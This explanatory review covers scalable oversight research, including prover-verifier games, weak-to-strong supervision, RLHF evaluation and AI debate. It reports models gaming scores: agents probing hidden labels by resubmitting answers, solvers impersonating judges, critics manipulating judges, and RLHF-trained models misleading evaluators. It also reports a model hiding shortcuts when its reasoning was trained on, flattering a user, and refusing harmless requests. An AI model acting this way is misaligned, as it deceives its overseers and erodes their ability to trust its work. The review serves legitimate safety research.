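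A single model plays both roles, and only its instructions differ.

A solution's exact reward depends on how its score compares with the average for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts in the helpful role score 3, 1, 0 and −4, for an average of 0. If the first is correct, it earns 3. If the second is incorrect, it loses 1. The other two do not beat the average, so each loses 1 even if it is correct. The reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being right, even in the helpful role. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. With that reward, the two roles soon developed recognisable styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to spot the style instead of the mistakes.

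The sneaky solutions became much subtler over the rounds. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade a seller has left, discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later one works out how much paint two flatmates need to cover 1,150 square feet when each gallon covers 400. Its only mistake is to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would do.

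The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers purely to attack it and counted how many training steps each needed to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Some attacks kept working for several more rounds when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

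The method worked only when the capability gap between prover and verifier was neither too large nor too small. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was apparently too weak to guide the training. On a question about the age of a girl's father, for example, it encouraged a solution that concluded he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it did not become more robust and the prover's solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they concede that better settings might have made the method work in either case.

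### Why the verifier moves first

The researchers also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. It states that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are in an equilibrium with the verifier moving first. The verifier commits to a rule for scoring solutions, knowing that the prover will then respond in whatever way earns it the most. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy. (Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium.)

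Suppose the players are in such an equilibrium. The two conditions then follow in three steps:

1. A verifier that gives every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0 makes no errors, whatever the prover does. The verifier could have chosen that rule, so in equilibrium it must also make no errors on the solutions it receives.
2. If any incorrect solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by submitting it. The verifier would then make an error, which contradicts the first step. So the verifier is sound.
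3. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it would gain by switching to a correct solution, because the theorem assumes that doing the assigned job always pays better than not doing it. So the helpful prover is always correct, and by the first step the verifier accepts its solutions.

The order matters because a verifier that moved second would only need to reject the mistakes the prover had already chosen, and other mistakes might still fool it.

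The proof's first step assumes that a perfect scoring rule is among the verifier's options. A small model may be unable to follow such a rule, so the theorem leaves out the capability gap. The proof also assumes that the prover can write any solution, and the reward that worked best in practice violates its assumption about rewards. So the theorem explains why the game has the right goal, but cannot show that training a weak verifier will reach it.

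In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) find another weakness in the earlier game on which OpenAI based its own. In that game, a prover sends one message and the verifier classifies the problem. They show that once the players may use a wider range of strategies, an equilibrium may not give a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. They propose letting the verifier question the prover over several rounds. In theory, an efficient verifier can check only problems like sudoku from one message, but it can check any problem in PSPACE through a longer exchange, as Bob does when he questions Alice.

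### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The analysis excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. All the accuracies in the paper's main graph lie between 65% and 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Source of the solutions | Problems the model solved | How well people judged the solutions |
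|---|---|---|
| Before training | Fewest | Well |
| Trained only for correctness | Most | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Final round of the game | About halfway between | As well as before training |

With each round of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though no person had rated any solution for clarity and the prover had to satisfy only a small model.

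The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker and less reassuring. In an earlier pilot, ten people had a minute to judge each sneaky solution, and they were less accurate on solutions from later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. But if the decline was real, the game trained one model to write both honest solutions that people could check and false ones whose errors people missed.

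The incorrect solutions in the main test were unintended errors by the helpful prover, so the test's evidence for soundness is limited to showing that people could catch errors from a model trained to be right. Only the pilot tested whether people could catch errors from a model trained to mislead.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the tax in OpenAI's experiment at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the checkable model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training. Together, these figures imply that the model started at about 40%.

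A hypothetical example shows why a tax of this size matters. Suppose each model answers 1,000 problems, and people use only the answers they accept. Suppose also that people misjudge 32% of the hard-to-read solutions and 17% of the checkable ones.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 800 | 544 | 64 | 10.5% |
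| Checkable, with the tax | 600 | 498 | 68 | 12.0% |
| Checkable, without the tax | 800 | 664 | 34 | 4.9% |

With these numbers, people who use the checkable model despite the tax end up with fewer correct answers and slightly more wrong ones, because better checking does not make up for the model's extra mistakes. Using it makes more sense when people cannot rely on the model to be right. If half of each model's answers were wrong, people would accept 160 wrong answers from the hard-to-read model and 85 from the checkable one. This assumes that people catch deliberate errors as often as unintentional ones, which the pilot gives some reason to doubt.

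Part of the tax may arise because the same text has to both solve the problem and explain the solution. False starts and repetition can help a model reason in writing, but they make a poor explanation. Training one model to play both roles may also have lowered accuracy, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, when the sneaky role was pulling the same model towards wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic, and suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

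### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The solver and translator started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The translator also plays two roles. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make it convincing, while a sneaky one learns the correct answer and must argue for a different one. Kim and Lee therefore change the definition of completeness so that the verifier need only accept translations whose answers are correct. This is more realistic, because a model may get some problems wrong and still give good, checkable arguments for the rest. They prove a theorem like OpenAI's, in which the equilibria are exactly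 the cases where the translator is faithful and its solutions are checkable.

On 1,024 test problems, the translator lost almost nothing:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The last row probably exaggerates the benefit. It comes from Kim and Lee's version of OpenAI's game, which used different models and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Kim and Lee also mention that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which might explain much of its low score. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative because it shows that a solution can be rewritten without changing its answer.

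Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of translations passed. But the translator's prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it, so a translator could pass by copying that one number. The test does not check whether the translation's steps match the solver's reasoning, or even support the answer.

In one of the paper's samples, a librarian lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver works out that today's figure is 126 and adds 42 to get 168. In the final round, the faithful translator gives the two daily figures and the answer, 168, but leaves out the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two figures and answers 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to do the addition.

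Kim and Lee present the final translation as an improvement because it is shorter and more direct. The translator's first attempt was wordy, but it did include the addition. Kim and Lee did not test any of the translations on people, so it remains unclear whether the translator removed the tax or removed part of what made the solutions checkable.

### Harder problems

School arithmetic is an easy test, since most adults could solve the problems themselves in a few minutes. Later experiments with harder questions suggest that the tax is sometimes avoidable, although they measure something slightly different.

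In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) added a second reward to ordinary training for correctness. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and gave the first part to a 3-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model reached the right answer from there, the larger one earned the extra reward.

| Test | Before training | Correctness only | With the extra reward |
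|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |

In this case, writing for a weaker reader slightly raised accuracy. This may be because a reward based on the smaller model's success favors sound intermediate steps, while the ordinary reward depends only on the final answer. However, the game includes no attempt to deceive the smaller model. A reader who can finish a good argument may still accept a bad one, so the experiment tests something closer to completeness than to soundness.

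Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar test to compare existing models without training them. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from twelve open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. Two weak models tried to finish each piece from many different points. The researchers define transfer utility as the weak models' average accuracy over all those points.

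OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models at 81% but came eleventh for transfer utility. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B came second for transfer utility but was only 58% accurate. Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between the two measures and conclude that current training favours reasoning that weaker models find hard to use.

The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than this suggests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and came first and third for transfer utility. The correlation between the twelve models' rankings on the two measures is about −0.17, which is too small to mean much with so few models. Length seems to matter more. The models that helped weak readers most tended to write far more, so GPT-OSS-120B may have done badly partly because it left out steps it did not need.

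A weak model's ability to continue an argument is useful evidence of whether it can check that argument, at least in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge complete solutions, some with errors that another model had inserted. The weak models judged solutions more accurately when the provers had higher transfer utility, and when they flagged one of these solutions as wrong, they were more often right. On the logic puzzles, the weak models raised fewer false alarms about these provers' solutions but did not catch more of the inserted errors.

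In graduate science, the benefit disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Checking a chemistry argument often requires facts that a small model does not know, and the argument being well ordered is not independent evidence that its facts are true.

### When nobody knows the answer

All of these training methods need problems with known answers. OpenAI's game uses the answers to check whether each solution is right, and whether the sneaky prover has produced a wrong one as intended. But people most need a checkable argument when they do not have the answer, such as when a mathematician is working on an open problem or a manager is choosing between strategies. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many solved problems would keep writing clearly on unsolved ones, but they could not test this with a single set of school problems.

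A verifier may also become less reliable as people use it to choose among more answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes experiments in which a program ran code to see whether it worked, while a trained verifier only predicted whether it would. As the number of candidates grew, the highest-rated one was increasingly likely to be a mistake the verifier had missed, and a measure of the verifier's soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32. Selecting candidates by running the code kept improving the results.

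Feeding true outcomes back to the verifier prevented nearly all of this exploitation. The verifier learned roughly ten times as much from outcomes for answers the model was currently producing as from the same number of outcomes chosen at random. OpenAI's loop similarly adds the latest sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data. But someone still has to obtain the outcomes, which takes much longer for a business strategy than for a program.

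Even a sound verifier checks only the argument it receives. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader judge whether a solution is correct, from explainability, which gives an account of how the model reached it. Separating the translator from the solver makes this difference clear, because the translator writes its justification after the solver has finished. The difference does not matter for an arithmetic problem about library books, but it does when people want to know why a model recommended something, for instance because they suspect it has a goal of its own.

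In that case, training the model to make its working look clear could do harm. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's reasoning may make the model more likely to hide its intentions. A separate translator leaves the solver's original working unchanged, so a supervisor who doubts the polished version can read the original, although it was too hard to follow in the first place.

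## A weak supervisor setting the task for a strong model

OpenAI could train its prover to write clearly because it already had the right answers to the problems. People who supervise a model much more capable than themselves often have only their own judgements to teach it with, and some of those will be wrong. In experiments since 2023, strong models have often worked out what a weaker supervisor meant and outperformed it, but they have also learned to copy or exploit its mistakes.

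### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
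2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

share of gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student recovers 15 of the 30 points in the gap, a share of one half. A student that only matches its supervisor has a share of zero, and one that does worse has a negative share. The share doesn't show how large the gap is, so a student that scores 61 when the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 62 also has a share of one half.

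The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and initial training took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which replies people had preferred in data used to train ChatGPT.

| Task | Share recovered by simple training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
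| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Using intermediate models as stepping stones |
| Human preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Letting the student read the replies first, without the ratings |

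Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. In chess, though, the same supervisor helped larger students less. Burns and colleagues got better results there by having each model label puzzles for the next larger one. On the language questions, larger students recovered more of the performance gap, so a wide capability gap is not always an obstacle.

The poor result for preferences matters most to people who want to tell a model what they want. Developers commonly do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model learns from weak judgements and recovers only a tenth of the gap, the first model will be trained towards a poor approximation of what people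 want.

### Inferring the task or copying the mistakes

A strong model may already know how to do the task, in which case the labels only have to show it which task the supervisor has in mind. Suppose the supervisor labels film reviews and often gets sarcastic ones wrong. The model has read many reviews, and its idea of what makes one positive fits most of the labels. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the model is unlikely to find a better explanation for the labels. But if the supervisor marks every review containing "not" as negative, that rule fits the labels better than the real task does, and the model may learn it instead.

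Burns and colleagues found signs of both outcomes. If a supervisor labels 60 of 100 examples correctly, a student that is always right will agree with it on 60, and a perfect imitator will agree on all 100. In the simple version of the experiment, students often agreed with their supervisors on more examples than the supervisors had labeled correctly, so these students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate.

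Training a strong student longer on a weak supervisor's labels can make it worse. Given unlimited labels, a student that fit them perfectly would reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes and recover none of the performance gap. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, it often improved at first and then declined before it had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping training at the best point would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

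Another remedy rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it worked slightly less well than simple training.

This remedy suits tasks where the student's judgement is better than the supervisor's. Whether a review is positive does not depend on who labels it, so a capable student can reasonably overrule a weak supervisor. The student has less reason to do so when the question is what the supervisor wants. For example, a doctor may know better than a patient which drug will stop the patient's pain, but not how much drowsiness the patient would accept in return.

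A model trained on flawed labels can also contain more knowledge than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to a model's internal activations. The classifier reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. When they first trained the model on the weak labels, the classifier reached 78%, which was noticeably better than the model's own answers after that training.

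The experiment's results may be better than people would get when supervising superhuman models, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 was not specifically trained to predict a small language model's mistakes, but future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. GPT-4's initial training also probably included text by people who could do many of the tasks well, but no such text exists for tasks that only a superhuman model can do.

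### AI agents take over the research

Theoretical work has since clarified when a student can beat its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training too long on weak labels, and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement, measured on the same scale, is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The assumptions are needed because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the effect as drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has.

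In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set up nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran their own experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was predicting which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst.

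Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days and 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers only adjusted existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have tailored their methods to the test.

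Many of the agents' methods used the strong model's knowledge to decide how far to trust each label. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched the way the strong model grouped them internally, and recovered 75% of the gap. Another, which recovered 93%, gave more weight to labels that agreed with a pattern in the model's activations, then favoured versions of the model that gave the same verdict whichever of the two replies came first. A student can apply this consistency check without knowing the right answer, because a preference that reverses when the replies swap places can't be right both times.

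The best method also worked on tasks that involved checking mathematics and code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's initial guesses were much poorer. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, but so far the 97% result comes from only one task and one pair of small models.

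The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary. An agent could also discover a hidden label by changing one of its answers, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they blocked some, the agents found new ones.

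Anthropic's researchers wanted better ways to learn from weak supervision, but they could measure only a score. The agents understood that they should raise it. The difficulty was that the researchers' description of the task mentioned none of the ways of raising the score that would not count.

### Answers that win approval

Human approval is also a score that a model can raise without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study led by the same researcher, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. It used two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs.

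The researchers tried two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and the other on people's judgements of answers to such questions. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

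New evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
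| Reading, judgements of such answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. With the second reward, evaluators did worse than chance on the reading questions. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to make false arguments consistent. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

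A faulty program can pass its evaluation without anyone asking for deception. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. It gives the right answer for [1, 5, 3] and [2, 8], but returns zero for a list of negative numbers. If those first two lists are the only tests, the program earns the full reward, and an evaluator who tries similar lists will approve it.

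The evaluators had little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read that much. Someone with more time would probably catch more errors. But the second reading reward came from people who had judged without a time limit, and training on it still made the answers more misleading to hurried evaluators. Careful judgements during training evidently do not protect people who later check the model's work quickly.

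Tools for detecting deliberate deception may not help either. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's activations and almost perfectly detects a model trained to write flawed code when a secret trigger appears. The method did no better than chance on their own models. Nobody had trained these models to mislead people on purpose, so there may have been no separate signal of deception to find.

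*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the result as a "performance illusion" and notes that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the case where approval rose by 9.4. It argues that a slightly wrong reward can cause a large, sudden change in behaviour. Suppose evaluators approve 70% of honest answers and 69% of polished but misleading ones. Training for approval then favours honesty. If approval of the misleading answers rises to 71%, the same training favours those, and the model may change its whole style.

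Flattery is another way to win approval. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, after an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, "That's incredibly powerful." *RLHS* (2025) proposes one remedy, which is to show evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. If the simulation is accurate, this would let them judge the outcome instead of the argument.

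### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives figures on what happened to a model's shortcuts when training acted on its written reasoning as well as on its solutions. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, as Anthropic's agents did when they ran the programs. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

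Over the course of training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, so the 61% does not mean that the model openly took 61% fewer shortcuts. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by the same 26% as their visible signs. Unmentioned shortcuts would then rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. Most of the apparent improvement would come from the model writing less about its shortcuts. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would conclude that the model was improving, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

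Google also did a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer used to compute the training signal. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. All four percentages come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The decline is consistent with Kirchner and colleagues' warning that such pressure may lead a model to hide its intentions.

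### What written rules add

Developers can also state their requirements in words. OpenAI, for example, has a model specification, a document of principles that its models should follow. A written rule can cover cases that no example included, and people can discuss and amend it without relabelling thousands of examples. But the more principles a specification contains, the more ways they can conflict. Fifty principles form 1,225 pairs, and the specification's writers cannot think through every situation in which two principles might conflict.

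*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts by giving models scenarios that forced a choice between values, then comparing their answers with one another and with the specification. Some scenarios exposed contradictions, where every possible answer broke one principle or another. A model can understand two contradictory rules perfectly and still be unable to obey both, which is why Fuller wanted laws to be free of contradictions.

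In other scenarios the rules were open to interpretation. Under OpenAI's specification, models should both adapt to users' preferences and remain neutral, and models balanced the two differently. If a user describes herself as a committed socialist and asks for a summary of the evidence on rent control, one model might emphasise the points she cares about, while another might give her the same summary as everybody else. Each answer follows one of the two principles, so a developer who wants a particular answer has to say which principle takes priority.

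If a specification is clear, models trained on it should mostly behave alike. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests a problem with the text, just as a drug label probably needs rewording if patients read it in different ways. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews the stress tests, reports that high disagreement strongly predicted problems in the specifications. Some models in the tests also systematically refused harmless requests.

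Even with a specification, a model needs a competent supervisor. As *Mind the Gap* points out, when principles conflict or leave something open, the people and training algorithms that rank a model's answers have to decide which principle takes priority. The model then learns from those decisions, including any mistakes in them. A developer who wrote "be neutral" may get a model that has learned how a few hundred annotators interpreted neutrality.

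Comparing several models can still reveal omissions, which Chen and colleagues found especially hard to catch by reading. If a rule is missing, two models may fill the gap differently, and their disagreement shows the developer where to look. The comparison fails when all the models fill the gap the same way. In one of the stress tests, OpenAI's models gave consistent answers that violated several principles at once, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

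## Debate and other oversight games at a measured capability gap

A supervisor who misses a strong model's mistakes could ask another strong model to point them out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this, called debate, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model, and training rewards whichever model convinces the judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so models learn to win by telling the truth. In experiments, debate has helped some weak judges and left others no better off. One extrapolation to a wide capability gap estimated that the judge would succeed barely more often than by guessing.

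### Checking one step of a long argument

Suppose a model drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses and claims that all of them are sound. A lawyer would need a long time to check them. In a debate, the model writes out its reasoning for every clause, an opponent names one step as wrong, and the lawyer checks only that step. An honest opponent can point to a mistake if the reasoning contains one, and if it contains none, any step a dishonest opponent picks will pass the check.

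*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that if a model takes T steps to solve a problem, an honest debater can win with roughly T log T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people have to answer does not depend on T. For a million-step problem, T log T is about 20 million, ignoring constant factors. In the 2018 version of debate, the honest debater might have needed an exponential number of steps, which no real model could carry out.

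Interactive proofs let a weak verifier question a strong prover. They work for tasks with exact mathematical definitions, but their main theorems fail when the answer depends on human judgements that nobody can write as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by making two provers compete.

The result depends on the demanding assumptions that the models can set out their reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time, and can predict how people would judge each step. The theorem also takes human judgement as its standard, so debate can at best reach the conclusion that people would reach after very long reflection.

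The theorem allows for judges whose answers vary at random, but shared mistakes are more serious. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If all five have the same misconception, consulting all of them is no better than consulting one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors.

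### Hidden stories and early results

In the first large tests with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for rival answers to difficult questions about a text. Neither one nor two rounds of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate had this advantage with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

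By 2024, language models had become better debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar gain from training models to debate copies of themselves. In both studies, the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

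Debaters in these experiments may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks such as mathematics and coding, where nothing was hidden from the judge, and on these debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy can also be a weak baseline for debate. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one experiment believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer in half the cases, such a judge is right only half the time.

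### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave the judge everything the debaters saw and let the debaters choose their positions. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of that model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

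The gains below are in points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones. The first three pairs worked on programming and the last two on puzzles.

| Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
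| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. The capability gap does not explain the pattern, since it is almost the same for the first and third pairs. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims.

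The gpt-oss judge checked solutions itself much less often when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it worked through the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. In both pairs where debate failed, the critic had no useful advantage and the judge checked less, so we can't separate their effects in this experiment.

Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. Measuring these effects requires a reliable answer key, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports dropping three sets of problems because too many of the listed answers were wrong.

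### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half held a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. In the basic condition, each person answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

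Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below 50% and could have improved just by becoming unsure and guessing. It ended with 53 correct answers from 92 people, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. But a second group who read debates before discussing them improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Together, the two debate groups ended at 61.3%, which guessing would be very unlikely to produce.

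Combining people's verdicts helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues formed groups and gave confident members' votes more weight, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models mostly knew the answers beforehand, so they had less to learn from the debates and more chances to be persuaded out of a correct answer.

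### Training against an opponent

The 2018 proposal was for a training method, but most experiments have used models not trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ones. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution by voting eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

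Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. Partway through training, it was impersonating the judge or an opponent in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

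The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. But the judge in this experiment could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, so it was not much weaker than the solver it supervised.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to object to them because it received a higher reward when the solver lost. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

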